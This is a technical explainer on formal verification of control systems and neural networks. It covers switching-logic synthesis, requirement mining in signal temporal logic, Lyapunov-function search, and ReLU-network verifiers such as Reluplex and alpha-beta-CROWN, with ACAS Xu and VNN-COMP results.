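A *hybrid system* switches between several modes, each with its own differential equations. A car is an example, because it accelerates differently in each gear. The condition that permits a switch is its *guard*. Switching-logic synthesis takes the modes as given and looks for guards that keep the system safe. No algorithm can do this for every system, since even checking whether given guards keep it safe is undecidable when the equations are nonlinear.

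Seshia's example is a car with three gears. It has seven modes, which are neutral and, for each gear, accelerating and decelerating. At speed ω, gear i has the efficiency

η = 0.99 · exp(−(ω − aᵢ)² / 64) + 0.01,

where a₁ = 10, a₂ = 20 and a₃ = 30. The speed rises at the rate η in an accelerating mode and falls at that rate in a decelerating one. The car starts at rest and has to be at rest again at distance 1,700. To be safe, it must keep its speed between 0 and 60, and its efficiency must be at least 0.5 whenever the speed is 5 or more.

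The structure hypothesis is that every guard is a box (one interval for each variable) with corners on a known grid. Here a box is a range of speeds. Nearly all the guards start at 0 to 60, which is too large, and the learner shrinks them. To label a speed as safe or unsafe for entering a mode, the learner numerically simulates the car from that speed and checks whether it stays safe until some guard allows it to leave the mode.

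When the car switches from first to second gear while accelerating, entering second gear at 20 is safe. To find the upper limit, the learner might try 40, where the efficiency of second gear is about 0.01, then 30, where it is 0.22, then 25, where it is 0.68. Of these, only 25 is safe, so the limit lies between 25 and 30. On a grid with steps of 0.01, the learner finds the limit in about a dozen simulations. Shrinking one guard may force the car to stay longer in the mode before that switch, which can make another guard unsafe, so the learner repeats the process until no guard changes.

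The resulting ranges allow the car to enter first gear at speeds from 0 to 16.70, second gear from 13.29 to 26.70, and third gear from 23.29 to 36.70. A hand calculation confirms the published range for second gear up to rounding, since that gear's efficiency is at least 0.5 when the speed ω is within 6.709 of 20.

When Seshia then requires the car to spend at least five seconds in each gear mode, the guard for accelerating from first into second gear shrinks to between 13.29 and 23.42. The upper limit falls to 23.42 because a car that enters second gear at that speed takes five seconds to reach 26.70, where the gear stops being efficient enough.

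The search can return an unsafe guard if the safe speeds don't form a box. If they were 10 to 15 and 20 to 25, for example, a search that started from 22 could find limits of 10 and 25 and return a guard that includes the unsafe speeds between 15 and 20. The box hypothesis is provably valid if every variable changes monotonically within a mode, as the speed does here, and the grid matches the finite precision with which the system records its variables. The grid also keeps the search finite.

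The method is sound and complete if the hypothesis is valid and the simulator always labels points correctly. The second condition is demanding, because labeling points correctly is undecidable in general and real simulators compute approximations. Seshia therefore says that the finished system needs separate verification if either condition is in doubt. He, Jha and Ashish Tiwari later extended the approach from safe to optimal switching logic.

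### Mining requirements from a model

Switching-logic synthesis starts from a precise safety property, which engineers often don't have. Jin, Donzé and colleagues, two of whom worked at Toyota, had encountered automotive requirements as vague as "better fuel-efficiency" and "resistance to turbulence". Old controller code often has no written requirements. *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* (2015) presents their method for extracting precise requirements from a simulation model of the controller and the machine it controls.

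They write requirements in *signal temporal logic* (STL), which describes how quantities change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities such as speed ≤ 120. "Always", "eventually" and "until" combine these, each with an optional time interval. For example,

eventually[0, 5] (x < 2 and always[0, 10] (x < 3))

means that at some moment in the first five seconds x is below 2, and that x stays below 3 for the ten seconds from then on. In a *template*, unknown parameters replace some of the numbers. The engineer supplies the template and the method finds the values.

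One of their examples is a model of a four-speed automatic transmission, with the throttle and the brake as inputs. The requirement that the car never exceeds 120 mph and the engine never exceeds 4,500 rpm turned out to be false. An engineer would then like to know which limits do hold, so the template is

always (speed ≤ p) and always (rpm ≤ q).

The search for p and q is a CEGIS loop:

1. The learner finds the tightest values that all the simulations so far satisfy. If these reached at most 110 mph and 4,300 rpm, say, the candidate is p = 110 and q = 4,300.
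2. A falsifier searches for throttle and brake inputs that break the candidate. It uses numerical optimization to steer the simulations toward a violation.
3. If it finds a run that reaches 125 mph, the loop adds this run to the list and returns to the first step. If it finds no violation, the loop ends and returns the candidate.

Fitting the parameters can be slow. With four parameters and 100 possible values for each, a plain search has 100 million combinations to check. But many templates are monotonic, meaning that raising a parameter only ever makes the requirement easier to satisfy, or only ever harder, so the learner can use binary search. Simple rules based on a template's form identify many monotonic templates but miss others, so Jin and colleagues also write monotonicity as a logical formula and use an SMT solver to prove it.

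The SMT solver does not prove anything about the car. In the oracle terms used earlier, the falsifier answers counterexample queries but not correctness queries, so its failure to find a violation does not show that there is none. If the loop returns p = 130, some simulation came within the search's precision of 130 mph, so a clearly lower limit would be false for this model. But the falsifier may have missed a faster run. The simulations are also finite, and for a requirement without a time limit the method assumes that each signal keeps its last value forever.

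The results also need to be read with care because a mined requirement describes what the model does, which may not be what it should do. Jin and colleagues use this difference to find bugs. To look for unwanted oscillation, they try to mine the requirement that a signal settles to a steady value within some time τ. An engineer then doesn't have to guess the size or frequency of the oscillation in advance, and each candidate requirement directs the falsifier toward behavior that earlier runs did not cover. The method exposed a bug in a prototype controller for the air flow in a diesel engine, and a designer confirmed it. The oracle's weakness doesn't matter for this use, because a run that shows a bug in the model does so whether or not the search was complete.

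Later work has improved the falsifier. Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2016), in *Symbolic-Numeric Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Software*, simulate the machine numerically but run the controller's code symbolically, so one pass can cover many values. Because falsification needs only a simulator, researchers also use it on systems with learned perception.

### Lyapunov functions

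STL can't express every property that control engineers care about. Jin and colleagues give stability as an example, because its definition requires that for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of a resting point stays within ε of it. Engineers usually also want the system to return to that point.

The standard proof of stability uses a *Lyapunov function*, a function V of the system's state that behaves like stored energy. It is 0 at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every motion of the system. The system therefore cannot leave a region where V ≤ c, so each such region is an inductive invariant for continuous time. Checking a candidate V is much easier than finding one, so the problem suits CEGIS.

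Suppose a cart has position x and velocity y, and a controller pushes it back toward 0 so that

x′ = y and y′ = −x − y,

where the prime now marks the rate of change. The structure hypothesis is V = x² + bxy + cy², with b and c unknown. The rate at which V changes is

V′ = −bx² + (2 − b − 2c)xy + (b − 2c)y².

The learner looks for b and c that make V positive and V′ negative at all the example states, and the verifier looks for a state other than (0, 0) where one of these conditions fails.

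1. The learner proposes b = 0 and c = 1, so V = x² + y². The verifier returns the state (1, 0), where V′ = 0. To make V′ negative there, b has to be positive.
2. The learner proposes b = 2 and c = 1, so V = (x + y)². The verifier returns (1, −1), where V = 0. This state requires b < 1 + c, and the condition on V′ requires b < 2.
3. The learner proposes b = 1 and c = 1. Now V = x² + xy + y² and V′ = −V. The verifier finds no violation, which proves that the cart always returns to rest at 0.

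The learner's queries are easy because each example state gives linear inequalities in b and c. The verifier's queries are harder because they contain products of x and y, and nonlinear arithmetic is slow to decide. If the system's equations also contain sines, the verifier's problem is undecidable in general. When the system's equations are linear, as they are for the cart, engineers can find V without the loop by solving one set of linear equations. CEGIS becomes useful when the system's equations are nonlinear.

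If no V of the assumed form exists, the system may still be stable, and a polynomial of higher degree may prove it. One can also search for the controller's constants together with V. Delphi's stability problems, described earlier, were also searches for a controller, but with a numerical library as the oracle. Recent work also uses neural networks for V, which allow more complicated shapes but give the verifier a much larger formula to check.

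## How is a trained neural network turned into a formula and checked?

Once training has fixed the weights, a ReLU network consists of linear equations and one choice per neuron: the ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At least one of h₁ and h₂ is always 0, and their sum is the distance between the inputs, so the sum can't exceed 1. A solver has to derive this bound from the formula alone.

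### The encoding

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give each neuron two variables, z for the weighted sum that goes into the ReLU and h for the value that comes out. To check the property h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, the formula needs four parts:

- **Linear equations:** z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁
- **ReLU constraints, one per neuron:** h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- **Input region:** 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
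- **Negated property:** h₁ + h₂ > 1

As before, the answer "unsatisfiable" proves the property. A deeper network adds equations and ReLU constraints for every further layer. SMT-LIB has no ReLU symbol, but it can express the constraint with "if … then … else":

```
(assert (= h1 (ite (>= z1 0) z1 0)))
```

Real properties have the same form. Katz and colleagues studied networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. Each network computes a score for each of five possible advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. One property is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The input region limits the distance to between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and the intruder's direction to within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and it also limits the intruder's heading and the two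 speeds. The negated property is that the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four. If a property instead requires a certain advisory to be chosen, its negation contains an "or", because any of the other four could be chosen instead. The solver can check those four cases one at a time.

Local robustness can be checked the same way, with a small box around the given input as the input region. To show that a network is robust at *every* input, one puts two copies of it in one formula and requires their inputs to be close. This doubles the number of ReLUs and leaves the inputs almost unrestricted. Katz and colleagues managed this check only for small networks.

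### Why splitting into cases is not enough

A neuron is *active* if z ≥ 0 and h = z, and *inactive* if z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Fixing each neuron as active or inactive leaves only linear constraints, which simplex can check. The example network has four combinations of active and inactive neurons. If the first neuron is active and the second inactive, for instance, h₁ + h₂ = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.

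A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Many cannot occur for any input, but the solver has to rule them out. The problem is also NP-complete.

The first verified networks were tiny. Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 case study was a network that predicts the position of a robot's hand from its six joint angles. The network had three hidden neurons and 141 training examples, according to the blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016). Its neurons used a smooth function instead of ReLU, so Pulina and Tacchella replaced that function with a coarser, piecewise linear approximation that allows for every value of the original. They refined the approximation after each spurious counterexample, as in the abstraction refinement described earlier for circuits. They also added these counterexamples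 to the training data, which made the network safer. The blog post points out that the hand's position could have been computed from the angles by geometry, without learning. Two years later, the method could still only handle networks with up to about 20 hidden neurons.

### Reluplex

Reluplex extends the version of simplex described earlier. That version lets a variable violate its bounds until simplex repairs it, and Reluplex also lets a neuron's z and h temporarily violate the ReLU constraint between them.

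The paper's worked example amounts to the network above with x₂ fixed at 0. Its equations are z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = h₁ + h₂, with x between 0 and 1. The question is whether y can be between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0.

1. The output y is below its lower bound, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To restore the equation y = h₁ + h₂, it also raises h₁ to 0.5.
2. All bounds and equations now hold, but the first neuron is inconsistent, because z₁ = 0 and h₁ = 0.5. Reluplex raises z₁ to 0.5.
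3. This breaks the equation z₁ = x, so x becomes 0.5. The equation z₂ = −x then makes z₂ equal to −0.5.
4. The second neuron needs no repair, since ReLU(−0.5) = 0 = h₂. Everything holds, and x = 0.5 is a solution.

Reluplex never had to choose a case for either neuron. In larger networks, though, one repair can undo another, and the repairs could go on forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron. When the count reaches five, a number that worked well in experiments, it splits on that neuron and tries the active and inactive cases separately. Since each neuron needs at most one split on any branch of the search, the procedure always ends.

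Reluplex also derives new bounds as it runs. In the example, x ≥ 0 implies z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, which determines the case for both neurons before the search starts. On the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the neurons often determined the cases for all the others. If the derived bounds contradict each other, Reluplex identifies which split caused the conflict and undoes all later splits at once, as a SAT solver does with its guesses.

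Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the aircraft networks. Each problem was to determine whether an output could reach a certain value, and in each case it could. With four hours per problem, Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three within about a second and timed out on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, taking from 2 to 93 seconds. Part of its advantage over the SMT solvers came from using floating-point numbers instead of exact fractions, which is much faster but allows rounding errors.

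### The ACAS Xu study

The aircraft networks were a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified flight hardware. They replaced it with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance, two angles and two speeds) and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can miss faults between the tested points.

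Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The times are totals for all the networks in a row, without the runs that timed out:

| Situation | Required advice | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower | score for "clear" below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same as 1 | "clear" never the worst option | 36 | refuted for 35, proved for 1 | 23 |
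| 3. Intruder ahead, approaching | not "clear" | 42 | proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly | not "clear" | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, coming from the left | "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away | "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left" | "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 |
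| 9. Intruder near, last advice "weak right" | "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away | "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The hours add up to about ten days. Checking Property 1 took 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and no search went deeper than about 70 nested splits.

The two properties failed for different reasons. The 35 networks that violate property 2 tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided this was acceptable, so the property was stricter than it needed to be. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, which simulations had also shown. The developers planned to retrain the network.

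The ten properties do not cover whether an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. That also depends on how the two aircraft move, which the formula does not describe.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs. For one of them, Reluplex found that changing each value by at most 0.05 could alter the advice, and proved that changes of up to 0.025 could not. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 but four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

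ACAS Xu is still a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 186 queries and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Unlike Reluplex, the best tools in the competition now compute bounds for the whole network first and split only where the bounds are too loose.

### Bound propagation and linear relaxation

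The simplest bounds are intervals. In the example network, x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1, so z₁ and z₂ are between −1 and 1, and h₁ and h₂ are between 0 and 1. Their sum is therefore at most 2, which is correct but too loose to prove the property h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. The bound is loose because intervals don't capture that both neurons depend on the same inputs. h₁ and h₂ can't both be 1, since the first requires the inputs (1, 0) and the second requires (0, 1).

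A *linear relaxation* keeps this connection. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so

h ≤ (z + 1)/2.

Applying this to both neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the property is proved without any splitting.

In general, let L and U be the lower and upper bounds of z. If L ≥ 0 or U ≤ 0, the neuron is *stable*, its case is known, and the verifier can treat it exactly. Otherwise it is *unstable*, and the verifier uses

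h ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L), h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z.

These three inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU. The relaxation is sound because the triangle includes every input-output pair the neuron can produce, but it is incomplete because the triangle also includes pairs the neuron can't produce.

For a deep network, the verifier starts from the output and works backward. It replaces each h with one of its bounding lines, then replaces z with the weighted sum from the layer before, and continues until only the inputs remain. To get an upper bound, it uses the upper line for every h with a positive coefficient and a lower line for every h with a negative one. The result is a linear function of the inputs. To find its maximum over a box, the verifier sets each input to the upper end of its range if the coefficient is positive and to the lower end if it is negative.

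There is only one upper line, but any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower one. The choice of α can greatly affect the final bound. For example, the true minimum of h₁ + h₂ is 0. With α = 1 for the first neuron and α = 0 for the second, the lower bound is x₁ − x₂, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the inputs cancel and the bound is 0. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to choose the slopes. DeepPoly sets each α to 0 or 1, whichever makes the area between the upper and lower lines smaller. α-CROWN improves the final bound by adjusting the slopes with gradient descent, which is also used to train networks. It can stop at any time because every choice of slopes gives a correct bound.

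Le and colleagues extended α-CROWN to a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. They proved that the mean error is at most 0.128 for a given range of disturbances, and the largest error in their tests with real radios was 0.082. The relaxation may have made the bound loose, or the tests may have missed the worst case.

### Branch and bound

Now take the property h₁ ≤ x₁, which holds because x₂ is never negative. The relaxation gives

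h₁ − x₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − x₁ = (1 − x₁ − x₂)/2.

Proving the property requires this to be at most 0, but it is 0.5 at the input (0, 0). In the real network, h₁ = 0 there, so (0, 0) is a spurious counterexample. It exists only because the triangle allows h₁ = 0.5 when z₁ = 0.

One split closes the gap:

- If the first neuron is active, h₁ = x₁ − x₂, so h₁ − x₁ = −x₂ ≤ 0.
- If it is inactive, h₁ = 0, so h₁ − x₁ = −x₁ ≤ 0.

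Branch and bound repeats these steps on a list of subproblems. It computes a bound for a subproblem and discards the subproblem if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it may run the network on the input where the bound is worst. If that input violates the property, the search ends. If not, the verifier splits an unstable neuron and adds both halves to the list. A subproblem with no unstable neurons left is linear, so a linear program can decide it exactly, which makes the method complete for ReLU networks. In the worst case it must examine 2ⁿ cases, but a good bound can eliminate many of them at once. A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of a neuron, which is practical for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but not for the thousands of pixels in an image.

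The order of the splits affects the size of the search. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, warn against always splitting the neuron with the widest range. For example, one neuron's z might range from −2 to 18 and equal 8 at the current spurious counterexample, while another's ranges from −4 to 4 and equals 0 there. At those values, the upper line is 1.0 above the true value for the first neuron and 2.0 above it for the second. If both neurons affect the output equally, splitting the narrower one removes twice as much error. Their method uses the spurious counterexample to find neurons like the second one.

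A verifier can remove some errors without a split by relaxing several neurons together. In the example network, h₁ − h₂ always equals x₁ − x₂, but a separate triangle for each neuron allows h₁ − h₂ to exceed x₁ − x₂ by up to 0.5. A single linear constraint on both neurons removes this error. Computing such constraints for every group of neurons takes too long, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for the few neurons that a branching rule would split first.

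### Mixed-integer programming

Solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, such as Gurobi, have their own version of branch and bound. They accept linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, give the standard encoding of an unstable neuron, with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ U·a and h ≤ z − L·(1 − a).

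If a = 1, the constraints force h = z, and if a = 0, they force h = 0. The encoding is exact, but the solver begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program. With L = −1 and U = 1, the last two constraints become h ≤ a and h ≤ z + 1 − a. Setting a = (z + 1)/2 allows the largest h, which again gives h ≤ (z + 1)/2. Liao and colleagues prove that dropping the whole-number requirement always gives exactly the triangle.

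This also shows why the encoding needs good values for L and U. In their comparison with Gurobi, Katz and colleagues used one very large constant M in place of both −L and U. With M = 1,000, the linear program's only upper bound on h would be (z + 1,000)/2, which is too loose to be much use. Gurobi may tighten such bounds itself, but the choice of M probably contributed to its poor result whenever it had to split.

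### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the first version as a from-scratch rewrite of the Reluplex procedure, with its own linear-programming engine and only limited reasoning about the network as a whole. The developers later added more of this reasoning, including bound propagation. Tighter bounds still make a large difference. When Shmuel and Katz added their partial multi-neuron constraints to Marabou, it solved 49% more robustness queries on networks that classify handwritten digits, and its running time fell by 17%.

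NeuralSAT returns to the DPLL(T) design of general SMT solvers. In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) argue that Reluplex gave up much of what makes those solvers fast. Reluplex handles the ReLU cases inside the theory solver and splits on demand, so the SAT solver learns no clauses about them. NeuralSAT gives each neuron a true/false variable for whether it is active. Its theory solver uses bound propagation and linear programming.

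Their example has inputs x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = −h₁ + h₂ − 1.

The property is y ≤ 0.

1. Before any guess, bound propagation gives only y ≤ 1. NeuralSAT guesses that the second neuron is inactive.
2. Then h₂ = 0 and y ≤ −1, so this case contains no violation. NeuralSAT learns the clause "the second neuron is active".
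3. An active second neuron means x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. From this, the theory solver deduces that the sum going into the first neuron is at least 0.5, so that neuron is active too. The bound improves to y ≤ 0.5.
4. With both cases known, y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. This is another conflict, and no guess is left to undo, so the property holds.

NeuralSAT needed only one guess for the two neurons because it deduced the rest. In such a small example, a learned clause does no more than ordinary backtracking would. In a large network, a learned clause may rule out three particular neurons all being active, and it applies throughout the search. Plain branch and bound could reach the same impossible combination on thousands of branches. NeuralSAT also restarts occasionally, dropping its guesses but keeping the clauses. On a set of hard problems, clause learning and restarts together increased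 the number it solved by 53%.

### α,β-CROWN

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs both on graphics processors, so it can bound many subproblems at once. The α in its name stands for the adjustable slopes of the lower lines, and the β for a way of using the conditions that splitting creates.

On the branch of the example network where z₁ ≥ 0, h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ and is never negative. But minimizing x₁ − x₂ over the whole square of inputs gives −1, because the square includes inputs with x₁ < x₂, which don't belong to this branch. A linear program would enforce the branch condition, but solving one for every subproblem is slow. α,β-CROWN instead subtracts β·z₁ from the expression, with β ≥ 0. Since z₁ ≥ 0 on this branch, the subtraction never raises the value there, so the minimum over the square is still a valid lower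 bound for h₁. The new expression is (1 − β)(x₁ − x₂), and setting β = 1 raises the bound from −1 to 0. As with α, every allowed value of β gives a correct bound, and the verifier searches for a good value by gradient steps.

According to the developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can also tighten the relaxation with *cutting planes*, which are extra linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of cases. It also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid, and for smaller networks it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

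Implementations normally compute the bounds for the hidden layers only once, at the start, because recomputing them for each subproblem takes too long. The bounds therefore become looser than necessary as the splits accumulate. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using the split conditions to shrink the input region. If a branch requires x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5, for example, then x₁ must be at least 0.5 and x₂ at most 0.5, which leaves a quarter of the original square. The verifier then evaluates its existing linear bounds on the smaller region. For one network with about 6,000 hidden neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing the bounds. On some problems the method reduced the number of subproblems by 96%. It is now part of α,β-CROWN.

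More computing time helps little when the bounds stay loose, because each further level of splitting can double the number of subproblems. Liao and colleagues show this on a handwritten-digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, trained without any method to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN proved local robustness for 33% of the images with 10 seconds per image and 40% with 2,000 seconds. Attacks had found counterexamples for only about 10%, so about half remained undecided. Liao and colleagues therefore give α,β-CROWN a short time limit and pass the unsolved cases to a mixed-integer solver. They encode only a few neurons exactly and use the triangle relaxation for the rest. To choose those few, they solve one linear program and check where its solution differs from the real ReLU. On six hard networks, this reduced the share of undecided images from 20–58% to 8–15%.

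## How large a network can be verified, and for which properties?

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, provides the broadest evidence of what these methods can do. Ladner and colleagues report that thirteen tools entered in 2026. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, where an instance is one network, one property and one time limit. The average time limit ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, most of them with a graphics processor.

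A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and none for a timeout, and it loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organizers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which makes the highest possible total 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
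| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. However, nearly a third of all instances come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only 128 hidden neurons. Without it, the share is 91%.

SuperSimple is a minimal tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, entered as a baseline. It uses gradients to look for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, first with fixed slopes and then with adjusted ones. If that fails, it stops without splitting the problem into cases. It still settled 46% of the instances. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods mainly help with finding proofs.

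Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It combines bound propagation with adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It also represents sets of values as zonotopes and star sets. A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1, to a center. A star set can also impose linear constraints on the coefficients. For the network in the previous section with z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁, intervals allow a square of values for z₁ and z₂, while a zonotope keeps only values on the line z₂ = −z₁. Vibecheck fell furthest behind α,β-CROWN on one benchmark, traffic-sign recognition. The same lab's older verifier, nnenum, came eleventh.

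α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 and settled 2,575 instances. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2 points and 2,437 instances. All 16 benchmarks returned in 2026, and α,β-CROWN's share of settled instances on them rose from 95% to 97%. Most of the gain came from classifiers for the CIFAR-100 image collection, where it went from 129 to 160 out of 200. On small vision transformers, it settled 125 of 200 in 2025 and 123 in 2026. Such small differences mean little, because some benchmarks used different instances in the two years.

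### Why parameter count misleads

The table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on eight of the benchmarks. Parameters are a network's weights and constants.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4 thousand | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13 thousand | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68–76 thousand | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
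| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| NN4Sys (databases, video streaming) | 33 thousand–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of it. The choice of instances partly explains this. VGGNet16 has only 18, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. For the transformers, the α,β-CROWN team kept only hard properties by removing those that a simple bound-propagation method could prove or an attack could refute.

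The size of the input region matters too. If each input to the neuron with z = x₁ − x₂ can differ from its value at the point (0.7, 0.2) by at most r, then z lies between 0.5 − 2r and 0.5 + 2r. If r is at most 0.25, z can't be negative, so the neuron is stable. If r is larger, the neuron is undecided and the verifier may have to split on it. When all neurons are stable, the network is linear on the region, and one pass of bound propagation gives the exact answer, however many parameters the network has.

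More inputs also widen the range of z. Suppose a neuron reads 3,072 color values, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. If every value can change by 1/255, which is one brightness level, z can shift by up to 0.6. If only one pixel can change by that much, z shifts by at most 0.0006. Large networks with few inputs can therefore be fairly easy to verify. The image generators in cGAN have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 cGAN instances.

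A network can even become harder to verify without any change in what it computes. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more undecided neurons. For a simple illustration, take a neuron whose z always lies between 2 and 6, so that it just outputs z. The expression

4 + ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are undecided, and the triangle relaxation allows a result that is too large by up to 1. On the 2026 benchmark made with ReluSplitter, SuperSimple settled 52 of 120 instances. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120.

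Parameter count does affect memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations keep all the weights and all the relaxation's coefficients on one graphics processor. The coefficients can take up far more space than the weights. The first layer of VGGNet16 has 3.2 million neurons, and writing each one's bound as a function of all 150,528 inputs would take about 1.9 terabytes. The graphics processors in the competition had at most 24 gigabytes. Verifiers avoid much of this memory use because many coefficients are zero. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also split the matrices across several processors, as developers do when training large models. This makes room for larger networks but doesn't by itself tighten the bounds.

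### Networks trained to be verifiable

Many trained networks are not robust, so a better verifier would only show this faster. Certified training is meant to produce networks that are robust and easy to verify. It computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs during training and penalizes the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer.

Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proved that no allowed change to the image alters the classification.

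| Images | Largest change per color value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
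| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

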